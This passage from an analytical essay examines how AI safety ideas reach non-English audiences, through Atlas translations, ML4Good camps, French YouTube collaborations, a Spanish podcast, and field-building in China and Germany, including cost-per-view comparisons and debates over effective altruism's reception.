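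The Atlas has had translation plans since at least 2025. Manifund's *AI Safety Atlas* page, a funding application on a site where donors choose projects, lists Mandarin as the highest priority and mentions volunteers for French, German and Portuguese. The two smaller budgets, €47,000 for six months and €94,000 for a year, covered revisions to the English text and some videos. Only the larger budgets paid for professional translation, along with other work. The €134,000 budget included a Chinese edition, and the €183,000 budget added two more languages. As of July 2026, the Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Atlas* (2025) entry still listed English as the book's only language, although the entry could be out of date.

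Revising before translating makes sense. According to the application's estimate, each section needed at least 20 hours of revision, and a chapter has three to five sections, so a translator who started too early would have to redo much of the work. Machine translation would be cheap, but someone who knows both French and AI safety would still have to read all 600 pages and check the changed ones after each revision.

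The Atlas is probably easier to translate than courses like BlueDot Impact's. BlueDot builds its courses from the best existing explanations, while the Atlas explains everything itself. Someone adapting a BlueDot course for Brazil would have to translate articles by many authors or find Portuguese articles that do the same job. The Atlas is one text with a consistent vocabulary, and anyone may reuse it.

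Relying on one text also means that any oversimplification in it reaches every course that uses it. Alejandro Acelas, who planned to teach from the chapter on risks at a machine-learning camp, liked a talk based on it but thought the talk left out some important details. The talk cited a result in which language models guided students through ordering a deadly pathogen, but Acelas pointed out that the models' plans contained critical errors and would not have worked. He also didn't want his students to hear only this view of AI's future. A local teacher who knows the research can make such corrections in class, but a translator usually can't.

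The evidence on the Atlas's quality comes from student ratings, which average 4.2 out of five for its newer chapters and 3.7 for its older ones. Neither the funding application nor the impact page includes a count of readers who went on to work in AI safety.

### ML4Good's regional camps

ML4Good runs free residential camps of eight to ten days that teach technical AI safety, with some governance and career planning. It began in France in 2022, and organizers have since held camps in several European countries, Brazil, Colombia and Singapore. Participants write code, hear talks, discuss risks and finish with a two-and-a-half-day project.

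In its *Autumn '26 Re-application* form, ML4Good tells people to choose a camp in their own part of the world, to reduce travel and build regional connections. ML4Good reserved its Colombian camp for participants from Latin America. Room, board and teaching were free, and ML4Good offered help with travel costs to anyone who couldn't afford them.

ML4Good teaches its camps in English, which it states without explanation on one application form. A Latin American camp brings together Spanish and Portuguese speakers, and a European one may have participants with ten first languages, so English is the obvious choice for a mixed group. It also lets experienced instructors move between camps. ML4Good could run a camp in Portuguese for Brazilians alone, but it would need teachers who know both the subject and its Portuguese vocabulary.

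English also affects who gets in. Carolina Oliveira, then one of ML4Good's two full-time employees, told Gergő Gaspar in an interview that a typical camp attracts 130 to 150 applications. ML4Good interviews about 40 applicants and accepts 20, or roughly one applicant in seven. This is less selective than MATS, which made offers to about one in 18 applicants for its summer 2026 cohort.

ML4Good used to select people from the written form alone, but it recently added an interview because language models had made it hard to tell who was really motivated. The interview lasts about 15 minutes and has three or four questions, mainly about the applicant's motivation and plans. In the summer 2026 form, the organizers also warn that they will reject AI-written applications, though they invite applicants to answer in bullet points or whatever form comes naturally.

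These rules disadvantage second-language writers less than a demand for polished essays would. But the interviews may bring back the problem of accents described earlier. An interviewer judging sincerity has to rely partly on how someone sounds, and people often sound less sure in a second language. Asking everyone the same few questions, as the recruitment researchers recommend, would reduce the risk.

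### What a camp produces

ML4Good's founder tried hackathons, talks and online courses before settling on camps. Oliveira said that camps persuaded more people to work full-time on AI safety than the alternatives did for the same money, but she gave no figures. Participants agree to fill in surveys after the camp so that ML4Good can measure its impact. There is little other follow-up apart from occasional meetups at conferences and updates by email or chat.

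The average camp costs about €30,000, or €1,500 per participant, and salaries are the biggest expense. One camp for 20 people cost only €22,000.

Arb Research's *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp*, commissioned by that camp's organizers, estimated that 5–10% of participants plausibly become AI safety researchers. If the same share held for ML4Good, each camp would produce one or two researchers at €15,000 to €30,000 each. This is a rough estimate because AI Safety Camp puts people into research teams for several weeks, while ML4Good is shorter and chooses people for their motivation. Some ML4Good participants would also have entered the field without the camp.

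The clearest local result comes from Brazil, where ML4Good held a ten-day camp in English with the Condor Initiative in July 2024. According to CeSIA, the camp led to the creation or revival of four AI safety groups in Argentina, Colombia and Brazil, including one at the University of São Paulo. The camp may have given people a reason to organize in Spanish and Portuguese afterward. CeSIA reported these groups within months of the camp, too early to know whether they would last.

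ML4Good also struggles to reach people who don't already know the movement. Oliveira called marketing a huge pain point and said the team hadn't worked out what message would attract new people or where to find them. For example, one participant in the 2025 French camp wrote in a comment on *My experience at ML4Good AI safety bootcamp* that they had been unsure about applying until they read that post on LessWrong. They came home with new contacts and a step-by-step plan for contributing to the field, but they were already reading an English-language forum when they decided to apply.

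### An introductory course in Italian and Japanese

Effective altruism groups in Italy and Japan translated written materials from the movement's introductory program, which includes some material on AI. The EA Forum page listing the translations includes Italian texts from late 2022 and early 2023 and Japanese texts from the summer of 2023. They cover readings, exercises and, in Japanese, introductions to the weeks of the course, the eighth and last of which is about what to do next.

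Judging by the titles, the groups changed little. Both versions keep a reading on air pollution in South Asia, though an Italian or Japanese organizer starting from scratch might have chosen a more local topic. One small change is that the Italian title of the English essay *Four Ideas You Already Agree With* adds "perhaps", which seems wise in a country where the movement is less familiar.

The AI readings include introductions to why alignment might be hard and when advanced AI might arrive, though the further reading on AI risks listed on the Italian page is marked in the page's title as being in English. An Italian student can therefore learn the basic argument in Italian but has to switch to English to study it in any depth.

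The organizers probably had little choice, because introductory essays are few and stay useful for years, while the technical literature grows every week. The listing doesn't give the number of people who took either course or the language in which the groups discussed the readings.

### A Spanish podcast

Podcasts avoid some translation problems because guests can explain their own work in their own language. In May 2024, Laura González Salmerón and Pablo Stafforini announced La bisagra de la historia ("the hinge of history"), a podcast of interviews with Spanish-speaking experts on some of the century's most important problems. Stafforini also directs Tlön, the translation group whose Spanish site launched in 2025.

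In the first two episodes, Adrià Garriga-Alonso discussed existential risk from large language models and José Jaime Villalobos discussed how law can protect future generations. Both researchers do most of their work in English, so they have to find Spanish words for it when interviewed in Spanish. This may help with the shortage of native-language vocabulary described earlier. A student in Bogotá also hears that someone with a similar background has made a career in the field.

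González Salmerón and Stafforini, the hosts of *La bisagra de la historia*, planned to release an episode every month. They soon fell behind, and a listener who had been waiting for a podcast like theirs asked on the EA Forum what had happened to it. One of the hosts replied that he was editing an interview recorded two months earlier. In it, Jaime Sevilla, director of the research group Epoch AI, discusses trends in AI models. The interview came out on March 7, 2025, and is the newest episode on an Audible page for the two hosts. A monthly schedule would have produced about ten episodes in ten months, but the hosts' announcement and its comments name only four.

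The podcast received financial support from Amplify, according to the announcement, which doesn't state the amount. Neither the announcement nor the Audible page gives audience figures. The announcement did well on the EA Forum, with 119 points, but the votes came mostly from readers of an English-language site. They show that people in the movement liked the idea of a Spanish podcast, but they don't measure how many people in Spain or Latin America listened.

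The main difficulty for podcasts and video channels was probably the hosts' time. Recording an interview takes an afternoon, but finding guests, preparing and editing take much longer, and people with the right knowledge usually have other jobs.

### French videos on AI risk

YouTube is the best place to compare audiences because it counts views the same way for every channel. Figures have been published for four French-speaking creators who have covered AI risk. CeSIA advised two of them, Ego and IA Mania, and described the results in its funding application, *Scaling AI safety awareness via content creators*. The other two are The Flares, a channel about the future of humanity, and Chez Anatole, a science channel that now concentrates on AI safety.

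| Channel | Published audience | Known support |
|---|---|---|
| Ego (one video) | Over 4 million views in its first months | About 20 hours of CeSIA's advice |
| IA Mania (one video) | 25,000 views | About 10 hours of CeSIA's advice |
| The Flares | Nearly 80,000 subscribers and 8 million views in about eight years | $6,000 for the first half of 2026, among other grants |
| Chez Anatole | Over 40,000 subscribers | Not stated |

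When Ego's video had passed three million views, CeSIA claimed that it had reached almost 10% of French YouTube users, which was too high. According to Advanced Television's *YouTube contributed €1bn+ to French GDP in 2024* (2025), 43 million people in France watch YouTube every month, so three million views would equal 7% of them even if each view came from a different person in France. People in Belgium, Quebec and West Africa also watch French videos. Three million views is still more than most AI safety organizations could hope for from anything they publish themselves.

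CeSIA checked facts, improved arguments and suggested angles, but wanted creators to keep their own tone and address the risks in their own way. This is closer to localization than to translation, since a French entertainer decided what would interest a French audience and the experts corrected the details. CeSIA also steered Ego away from a message it thought would leave viewers feeling paralyzed. IA Mania was harder to advise because his earlier videos had been more enthusiastic about rapid AI development, but CeSIA was quite satisfied with the result.

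This approach gives up some control over the videos. CeSIA expected about one in six to fall below its own standards, and accepted this to work with people whose audiences already trusted them.

Some evidence suggests that viewers absorbed the video's content. It had more than 300,000 likes, or 7.6% of its views, which one commenter compared with an average of about 3.4% for the popular YouTuber MrBeast. When Clément Dumas gave an AI safety talk at his university, he found that many of the students had seen the video and already knew the basics of alignment. Members of his family also asked him about it. After the video came out, France's main television channel, TF1, asked CeSIA for an internal presentation.

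Smaller channels depend on one person's time. In *Expanding Francophone awareness of AI safety through The Flares*, Gaetan Selle asked for $60,000 to work on his channel full-time for a year. In 2025, when he had very little time for the channel, he produced one video essay and around ten podcast episodes. In the first months of 2026, with a two-month fellowship and a grant that covered one day a week, he made five video essays and five podcast episodes, and the channel gained nearly 2,000 subscribers.

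Chez Anatole's creator writes in Manifund's *Science YouTuber (40k+ subscribers) making AI safety accessible in French* that French has "little to none" of the good AI safety content that exists in English. "None" is an exaggeration, since one video has four million views and The Flares has been running for eight years. The founder of the Spanish newsletter mentioned earlier had a similar impression of Spanish content. Both may have had higher standards for what counted. Material in these languages may also be scattered across channels that don't link to one another, so each new creator thinks they are starting alone.

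### What a view costs

CeSIA predicted that a full-time employee advising YouTubers for six months, at a cost of $36,000, could generate views for about one cent each. It estimated a 50% chance of more than two million views within a year and a 10% chance of more than ten million.

CeSIA compared its plan with Kurzgesagt, a German studio whose animated science videos have a worldwide audience. It estimated that Open Philanthropy was paying the studio roughly $2 million a year for about ten videos with five million views each, or four cents per view. By this estimate, CeSIA's plan would cost a quarter as much per view.

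The gap narrows under other reasonable assumptions. The one-cent figure uses the average outcome, which a small chance of a huge success pulls upward. At the median of two million views, the cost is 1.8 cents per view. Open Philanthropy's *Kurzgesagt — Video Creation and Translation* records a contract of about $2.65 million over two years, or $1.3 million a year. If that was all the money involved, each view cost 2.7 cents. At these figures, CeSIA's lead shrinks from four times to about one and a half. Part of the contract also paid for translating older videos into other languages, and CeSIA may not have counted those views.

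Its two finished projects show how much the cost per view depends on luck. The budget works out at about $40 an hour, so Ego's video cost CeSIA around $800, or 0.02 cents per view, while IA Mania's cost $400, or 1.6 cents per view. IA Mania's cost per view is close to the median forecast and is probably the better guide to an ordinary collaboration. Neither figure includes the YouTubers' own production costs, which their advertising income presumably covered.

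Selle's channel would cost somewhat more. He promised at least two video essays a month for his $60,000, or about $2,500 each. An essay that matched one of his recent successes, which had 104,000 views, would cost 2.4 cents per view, but most would probably get fewer views. He would also produce podcast episodes for the same money.

A view can last thirty seconds or half an hour, so Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, count the minutes people spend watching a video instead. (GiveWell is a charity evaluator.) They multiply the video's views by its length and the average share of it that people watch. They then adjust the total for the importance of the audience, how well the video conveys its message, and how much the funder agrees with that message, and divide by the cost, including the value of the creator's unpaid time.

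Abramovitch and Chen estimated that good AI safety channels produce 150 to 300 adjusted minutes of viewing per dollar. Paying YouTube to promote a video buys about eight unadjusted minutes per dollar, and paying people the world's average wage to watch would buy ten. The channels they discuss are in English. If viewers of a CeSIA-advised video watched five minutes each, a cost of one cent per view would work out to 500 minutes per dollar. But this leaves out the French creators' own costs, which Abramovitch and Chen would have included.

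One creator of short videos also disputed their data. He calculated 389 adjusted minutes per dollar for his own work, where they had listed 18. He thought they had undercounted his viewing time by a factor of ten and overstated his costs. Abramovitch defended the cost figures because he had valued everyone's unpaid work in the same way. The creator said people watched only about 12% of his most popular podcasts, far less than the 33% the analysis assumed for most channels, so the analysis may have overrated podcasts.

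The audience score is the biggest uncertainty for videos in other languages. A random person scores one, and Abramovitch and Chen expect most audiences to score between one and ten. A funder who mainly wants new researchers might give a general French audience a low score, since few viewers could take a job in Berkeley. Selle argues for a higher score because Europe plays a major role in regulating AI and French voters influence it. The choice of score could easily matter more than any difference in production costs.

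A reply on the EA Forum, *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos*, objects that minutes watched are the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act. There is a little evidence on whether English videos do that. Almost everyone Abramovitch asked to name an AI safety YouTuber mentioned Robert Miles first, and three people said they worked in the field because of his videos. That is a tiny number, but the French and Spanish projects report no such cases.

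### Who pays for it

The largest known contract, $2.65 million, went to Kurzgesagt, a channel with an established worldwide audience. That is over 400 times the $6,000 that The Flares received from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology. Translating Kurzgesagt's scripts gives viewers in many languages the same presentation of the subject, whereas Selle writes for French speakers and can respond when French politicians debate AI.

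The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Media Accelerator* funds videos, newsletters and podcasts about AI risk and lists its location as remote and global. Open Philanthropy had supported The Flares by December 2021, according to *French 2D explainer videos on longtermism (English subtitles)*. A donor offered to fund CeSIA's plan to advise YouTubers, but the application had already closed, so the donor had to ask CeSIA to reopen it.

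Other support requires speaking English and travelling abroad. The Frame Fellowship, which Selle attended, took place in San Francisco from January to March 2026. Frame's *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* reports that the program chose 11 people from more than 150 applicants and gave them studio space, funding and mentors such as Miles. In eight weeks they made over 260 pieces of content, with an estimated seven million views. Selle's output rose during the fellowship, so the trip seems to have been worthwhile for a French channel. But a creator who speaks only French could hardly have taken part, even though they might know the audience just as well.

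The Flares also relies on English speakers. It has interviewed experts such as Anders Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong in English, with French captions. The captions let viewers who don't speak English follow the conversations, but reading them takes a casual viewer more effort than listening to an interview in French.

Ideas also spread without any of these funders. In January 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published a long essay on the risks of advanced AI. The next day, according to Calvin Duff's article in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Frontiers*, an influential account on the Chinese app WeChat published a breathless summary for readers in mainland China. This was faster than any of the paid translations described earlier. But a news account has to attract readers, so it is likely to pick the most dramatic claims and leave out the qualifications.

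### Are local-language communities dead ends?

One worry about teaching AI safety in people's own languages is that students will learn the arguments and meet others who share their concern, then discover that the papers, the fellowships and most of the jobs require English. Organizers might serve them better by sending them to a course taught in English from the start. The opposing view is that most of these people would never have taken such a course, so without a local introduction they would have had none.

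ML4Good mostly avoids the language problem by admitting people who can already study in English. Its participants can go straight on to English papers and fellowships, but its results don't show what would happen to a talented Colombian mathematician with weak English, because that person is unlikely to apply. The camps reduce travel costs and make it easier to meet people, but they don't reduce the language barrier.

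The French university course lowers the language barrier a little. Students can hear an idea explained in French, then read about it in English, and ask a teacher when they get stuck. Many of them will need English for the rest of computer science anyway. For future researchers, this mix seems better than an all-English or all-French course, though CeSIA has published no comparison.

People who won't become researchers may not face this dead end. Selle directs worried viewers to the website of Pause IA, the French branch of the PauseAI campaign, which has tools for contacting elected representatives. A French voter can write to a French member of parliament without knowing any English. Selle doesn't say how many viewers have done so, but Pause IA might be able to count them from the links they followed.

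Local organizations also create a few jobs where the local language is an advantage. When CeSIA announced its launch, it had eight employees and three freelancers, and it was holding round tables with French regulators and advising on a national body to evaluate AI systems. It also keeps in touch with people abroad, and one issue of its newsletter, *Cerveaux affamés*, has an English version below the French text. Eleven positions are few for a country of 68 million people, but a fluent French speaker with ordinary English might have a better chance at one of them than at a job in London.

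The case for having reached new people is strongest for Ego's video. The students Dumas met discovered AI safety through a YouTuber they already watched, without having looked for it. ML4Good had been trying to find such people and didn't know where to look. It could ask applicants to its next French camp where they first heard about AI safety and count how many name a video in French.

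## Effective altruism as the messenger in China and the German-speaking countries

The French YouTubers whom CeSIA advised could leave out any part of AI safety's culture that would have annoyed their viewers. In China and Germany, many of the people who first promoted the subject were effective altruists, so their audiences heard about the risk together with a movement and its ethics. A researcher may dislike effective altruists, disagree with longtermism, or doubt that advanced AI is dangerous, and may hold any of these views without the others. A different spokesperson might persuade someone who dislikes the movement, but would do little to persuade someone who doubts the risk.

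### A Chinese writer on LessWrong

In April 2023, the Chinese government published draft rules on generative AI, and some people abroad took them as a sign that China might join a treaty to limit the technology. Lao Mein, a pseudonymous Chinese writer, called this ignorance in the LessWrong post *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* (2023). Lao Mein wrote that nobody in China was discussing the rules and that people were complaining that Baidu's language model was much worse than ChatGPT.

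Lao Mein had looked through Chinese forums on effective altruism, rationality and AI safety and found mostly expatriates and people living outside China, who posted in English and repeated Western ideas. One proposal was to translate Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter* fan fiction, which has drawn many English speakers to LessWrong. Lao Mein urged people not to, and a reader replied that a translation already existed and had fairly good reviews. Chinese effective altruists had spent more than five years trying to build an AI safety field, but Lao Mein could see none.

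The post's main explanation was a shortage of people who could deal with both Western effective altruists and Chinese engineers. But Lao Mein also called the idea of effective altruism "foreign and repulsive to the Chinese mindset." Chinese acquaintances had called it childishly naive for an American to go to college out of a wish to change the world.

In the comments, Lao Mein added that people in China held volunteering in contempt, because anyone whose labor was worth something wouldn't give it away. Working harder at one's own job was different because employers rewarded it. Donating to charity seemed as naive as volunteering. Lao Mein had lived comfortably on $12,000 a year, in a family that had once managed on a fraction of that, and saw no reason to give money to people who lived better.

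People didn't find AI risk itself odd. They listened, thought about it briefly and mostly forgot it. Coworkers told Lao Mein that it sounded really interesting and that they would consider moving to a company working on the problem if it paid a lot. Lao Mein concluded that AI safety should quickly separate from effective altruism and leave out rationality too.

Effective altruists don't usually ask people to work for free, though. One reader pointed out that the movement also considers volunteering at a local charity naive, and another that it tries to pay its staff well and tells them not to burn out. Lao Mein's coworkers might therefore have liked a typical AI safety job offer. But the word "altruism" may put such people off before they hear about the salary, and the movement's first Chinese name, which implied great self-sacrifice, probably made this worse.

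### Readers who wanted evidence

One commenter disliked the post because it offered "~0 evidence" for claims that newspapers or other sources could have supported. Lao Mein later promised a detailed post with many citations on why altruism was a bad match for China.

Some readers offered their own explanations. One linked to an article about Chinese bystanders who don't help accident victims, partly because they may be blamed for the accident. This explains why people might fear helping strangers, but not why they would despise those who do. Another reader guessed that most Chinese families remember being duped by people who claimed to be morally superior. Both are plausible, but they are guesses about more than a billion people.

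A Chinese reader who had not lived in the country since 2015 disagreed with much of the post. They recognized some of the attitudes it described but didn't think they were dominant, and knew many young Chinese people who valued equality, freedom and altruism. *Sanlian Life Week*, a Chinese weekly, had recently interviewed the reader about AI safety. The interview got more than 100,000 views on WeChat and only positive comments, and a few people got in touch afterward out of interest in effective altruism or AI safety.

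The two accounts are compatible because Lao Mein was describing engineers at work, while the reader was describing friends and people who chose to read a magazine interview. Neither sample is representative, and the reader has been away from China since 2015, which limits their account. The interview is the more useful evidence because others can check it. It shows that an AI safety advocate could get a friendly hearing in the Chinese press, but not whether readers liked the altruism or only the discussion of AI.

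The reader agreed with Lao Mein about the shortage of people who could connect the two worlds. Lao Mein knew of only one group doing technical alignment research in China, and its founder was paying for everything himself because he couldn't find his way through Western nonprofit funding. Lao Mein suspected that Chinese effective altruists hadn't funded him because each side assumed the other would have made contact if money were needed. Someone from the group replied that it was still studying how an AI's goals might break down when its understanding of the world changes, but that a lack of funds had slowed the work.

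### Higher pay and fewer loyalty tests

In a follow-up post in May 2023, Lao Mein called effective altruism a "toxic brand" in China and proposed that funders instead recruit by overpaying researchers to do open-ended work that other scientists would recognize as science, such as interpretability, and letting them tell their friends. Lao Mein estimated that top machine-learning graduates started at over $100,000 a year, but that people with skills Western companies would hire for started at about $30,000.

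Lao Mein also objected to what the post called purity tests. Some effective altruist employers wanted only people who would never work on making AI more capable, and Chinese researchers found this "extremely repugnant." The test makes some sense for a safety organization, which doesn't want to train staff for the companies it worries about. But an engineer from a culture where people change jobs for better pay may hear it as a demand for loyalty.

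High pay attracts people who mainly want money. A commenter on the first post warned that earlier recruiting drives had brought in people who made no progress on the core problem. But employers can judge candidates by their research, and someone who has published a good interpretability paper has shown some ability, whatever their motives.

Another reader thought the lack of AI safety work in China came almost entirely from the language barrier, and that Chinese audiences would respond to a competent presentation much like Western ones. The reaction of Lao Mein's coworkers partly supports this. They found the problem interesting when they heard about it from a colleague, presumably in Chinese, but then shrugged and went back to work, so an explanation in Chinese was not enough to recruit them.

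### Scientists as messengers

Other people in China heard about AI risk from computer scientists. *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book by Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, argues that AI systems should stay uncertain about what people want, so that they have a reason to accept correction. Russell also co-wrote a standard AI textbook, so a Chinese professor would probably know his name even without having heard of effective altruism.

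Before the Chinese edition appeared, a LessWrong user asked why there wasn't one and whether influential Chinese researchers read English well enough not to need it. Someone answered that a Chinese publisher would first have to buy the rights, and suggested persuading one by promising to buy 1,000 copies. The published edition carried endorsements from two leading figures at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a major research lab: Huang Tiejun, a professor at Peking University, and Zhang Hongjiang, then the academy's chairperson. Zhang also discussed the book with Russell at one of China's most prestigious AI conferences.

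According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, Huang published an article in 2015 on a machine "superbrain" that could surpass people, and was mostly hopeful about it. In 2021, he and six colleagues wrote one of the first substantial Chinese papers on the dangers of artificial general intelligence. Their summary of possible solutions drew on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, one of the founding texts of the Western field, which they could cite without joining any group.

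The endorsements did more to give the subject standing than to produce research. The same essay describes the 2021 paper as confused in places, for instance in using "consciousness" to mean both the ability to learn efficiently and a tendency to escape human control. Huang signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He later said that people should build stronger shields rather than blunt the spear. His academy has not been a major producer of safety research.

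According to the essay, Chinese scientists are unlikely to say such things to please foreigners, because most of the statements it cites come from Chinese speeches and articles for Chinese audiences, which nobody promoted in English. However, the essay suggests that some scientists may comment on AI safety partly to look farsighted.

Singer and colleagues also trace Chinese interest in catastrophic risk to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. Later supporters included Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize), and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. Invitations abroad strengthened their position. The topic became more respectable in China when well-known Chinese figures attended the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain and signed a one-sentence statement on extinction risk published by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit.

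### Concordia AI

Concordia AI, the Beijing group behind several reports cited earlier, worked mostly through such scientists. In 2022, one of its analysts described a lecture series that the group called the first on AI alignment in China. The speakers included Max Tegmark and Brian Christian, who like Russell had written popular books on AI, and the researchers Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah. Concordia translated several alignment texts into Chinese to publicize the lectures.

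In April 2023, Lao Mein had called the group the only significant one in China and dismissed it for doing nothing but field-building. Less than seven weeks later, it co-hosted a full-day forum on safety and alignment at the Beijing academy's annual conference. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI asked Chinese researchers to contribute to alignment research, Russell and Yao discussed how to avoid an arms race, and Geoffrey Hinton explained why machines more intelligent than people might arrive earlier than he had thought. Huang also spoke. An engineer at an ordinary AI conference could hear the argument from people who had built the technology.

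Effective altruism still contributed to this. Concordia's analyst described the lecture series in an EA Forum post based on a talk for an existential-risk conference. Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* introduces Concordia's founder, Brian Tse, as a policy affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. Tse and his colleagues were the kind of intermediaries Lao Mein thought were missing. They could approach Western speakers through one network and Chinese professors through another, and the audience didn't have to care about the Western network.

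Concordia says it is independent of governments and political groups and receives no funding from them. The China Media Project, however, calls it well connected and thinks it amplifies Beijing's promises on AI safety, which outsiders should compare with Beijing's actions. A group that needs good relations with Chinese professors and officials probably can't criticize them as freely as a LessWrong user can.

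The order in which people learn things may also explain why this approach worked. In the discussion of Concordia's lectures, an EA Forum reader argued that translators should start with an alignment course because general texts on effective altruism require too many steps. A student has to want to do good, like the movement's ideas, accept that alignment is important, and then look for a way to work on it. If half the students dropped out at each of the first three steps, only one in eight would reach the last. The reader added that even people who got through every step would find few structured ways to learn the subject in Mandarin.

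### What China looked like in 2026

Lao Mein predicted in 2023 that China would still have no AI safety field in five years if nothing changed. The number of papers began to grow almost at once. According to *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Chinese researchers published nearly 15 technical papers a month on the safety of advanced AI in the six months before May 2024. Concordia's database shows an increase from a couple a month in 2023 to 50 to 60 a month by mid-2026.

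Safety research grew worldwide over the same period, so China's output would probably have risen without Huang, Russell or Concordia. Lao Mein may also have missed part of the field by looking for it on forums. A Peking University laboratory was releasing alignment software in the spring of 2023, and its members had no need to post on an English-language expatriate forum.

In *Nathan Goes to China*, a July 2026 episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, the American host Nathan Labenz reports that most of the safety research he found in China came from universities. The country has no equivalent of the American nonprofits that grew up around effective altruism, because nonprofits there need official approval and mostly provide conventional services. The researchers he met had ordinary academic careers, and he doubted that a typical member of the Bay Area community would find anyone like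 themselves.

Labenz asked a professor who had published a lot on AI safety whether people there spent lunch comparing their estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe, as people do in the Bay Area. The professor said they didn't and asked whether Americans really did. They didn't read *AI 2027* either, because it was too political. Someone else told Labenz that some people in China consider AI safety a Western plot to slow the country down, though he met nobody who believed it.

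Yet the same researchers followed Western safety work closely. Labenz attended the launch of an AI safety hub at Tsinghua University in Beijing, where several speakers named Constellation in Berkeley and LISA in London as models. Researchers showed the logos of Western safety organizations on their slides as inspiration. Open Philanthropy paid for part of LISA, so money from the effective altruism movement had helped create something Chinese academics wanted to copy, though they did not adopt the movement's manners.

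His account is limited because he relied on interpreters, promised not to name the people he met, and mostly talked with people willing to host a foreign podcaster. Someone who thought AI safety was a plot would probably have declined to host him.

Looking for a specifically Chinese approach to alignment, Labenz also asked several people whether anyone was trying to base an AI's values on Confucian thought, and found nobody who was. One professor explained that they were all engineers and that their generation was probably the weakest in Chinese history on traditional philosophy. This is a warning for foreigners who try to adapt the message. In 2023, a reader had answered Lao Mein with a GPT-4-generated list of sayings by Confucius and other ancient thinkers, and Todd had suggested quoting Mozi. Such quotations might appeal to a general audience, but a machine-learning professor may find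 Hinton more persuasive.

Chinese writers make the same choice. When experts at a Beijing laboratory explained the government's 2024 framework on AI risks, they cited Hinton and a statement by an international meeting of scientists, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025).

(Another reader of the 2023 post proposed rewriting the arguments as Communist Party slogans, such as "We do not know how to build an AI with Chinese characteristics." Lao Mein thought that Westerners should not attempt this.)

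### Doubts about the risk itself

People may doubt AI risk even when they hear about it from someone other than effective altruists. A commenter on Lao Mein's post summarized an April 2023 article in China's *National Business Daily*, in which several academics played down the call for a pause. They argued that GPT-4 only did what people told it, or that no computer could exceed human intelligence. Both arguments dispute the risk itself and have nothing to do with altruism.

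By 2026, more Chinese experts took the risk seriously, but they disagreed about how urgent it was. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI, warned in July 2025 that people could lose control of systems that improve themselves. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank accepted this was possible but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

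*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) gives differing impressions of the Shanghai conference. Alvin Graylin found that regulators cared mainly about controlling information and that AI companies treated safety as compliance. He thought proposals about loss of control were unlikely to gain support, and that foreigners would do better to propose cooperation against people who use AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks. Paul Triolo saw a safety community that was maturing quickly, including a Beijing group that studies catastrophic and even existential risks.

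Graylin and Triolo were partly describing different people. Graylin's contacts were close to regulators and companies, while Triolo concentrated on research institutes. The regulators' views may also be changing, since Concordia AI reported in September 2026 that China's AI regulator had flagged loss-of-control risks. The institutes probably matter more to a Chinese researcher choosing a subject, because that is where the researcher would work.

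### A German search for "longtermism"

In Germany, the organizer of the translation project described earlier was mainly worried about the press. In 2022, a German web search for "longtermism" turned up articles in two major newspapers that portrayed the idea as far from reality and potentially dangerous, but no explanation by anyone in effective altruism. Germany had the largest effective altruist community outside the English-speaking countries, and the organizer had heard of similar search results in other languages.

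The organizer spent about ten hours a week for three months having texts translated into German. They included an introduction to longtermism, articles by 80,000 Hours on its main causes, and essays on why this century might be unusually important. The organizer hoped to give journalists and academics a reliable account and make misconceptions rarer. The texts were not yet online when the organizer described the project, so the description offers no evidence that they changed anyone's mind.

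An explanatory page helps much more when critics have misunderstood longtermism than when they understand it and disagree. A journalist who thinks longtermists want to ignore climate change could learn something from a list of frequently asked questions. One who objects to weighing people alive today against trillions who may never exist will find that many longtermists do reason this way.

The organizer partly recognized this problem. In the write-up, the organizer still called translations valuable and encouraged others to run similar projects, but warned that translated texts can seem foreign and provoke opposition, and that translators copy the original's framing along with its words. The organizer had become less enthusiastic about a central organization to translate texts into many languages, since local people can do most of the work best. The organizer recommended writing introductory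 texts from scratch in German and translating only the more scientific ones. To find a good German word for "longtermism", the organizer held a small competition and surveyed a few members of the public about the candidates.

Lao Mein and the German organizer both warned against importing ideas unchanged, but they differed on whether AI risk should lead people to effective altruism. The German project treated it as a way into the movement, since people who looked up AI safety or nuclear risk in German might then discover effective altruism. Lao Mein wanted people to care about AI safety without encountering the movement at all. Lao Mein's approach seems better if the only aim is to find alignment researchers, while the German one makes sense for an organizer who also wants donors and volunteers for other causes.

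### Critics in Europe

The best-known European criticism concerns ethics. Émile Torres, an American philosopher and former longtermist who took a doctorate in Hannover, argued in 2021 that longtermism could lead people to neglect present suffering, or even to excuse terrible acts for the sake of a vast future population. Longtermists such as MacAskill answer that caring about future people doesn't justify violating the rights of people alive now. This reply addresses the charge about terrible acts better than the charge of neglect, because money and attention spent on the far future aren't available for the present.

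Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who then worked on existential risk at Oxford and Cambridge, made a different criticism in the same year. They supported studying how humanity might end but objected that the field had tied this work to a techno-utopian outlook that few people share. In that outlook, extinction is bad mainly because it would prevent a technologically advanced future. They wanted a more diverse field and more democratic decisions about risk. A German scientist could accept these criticisms and still work on alignment.

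Other researchers reject the claim that AI is a serious risk. Yann LeCun, the French computer scientist who led AI research at Meta, told Yudkowsky on Twitter that AI takeover was a fantasy. Better German texts about longtermism would not have changed LeCun's mind, because he disagrees about what AI systems will do.

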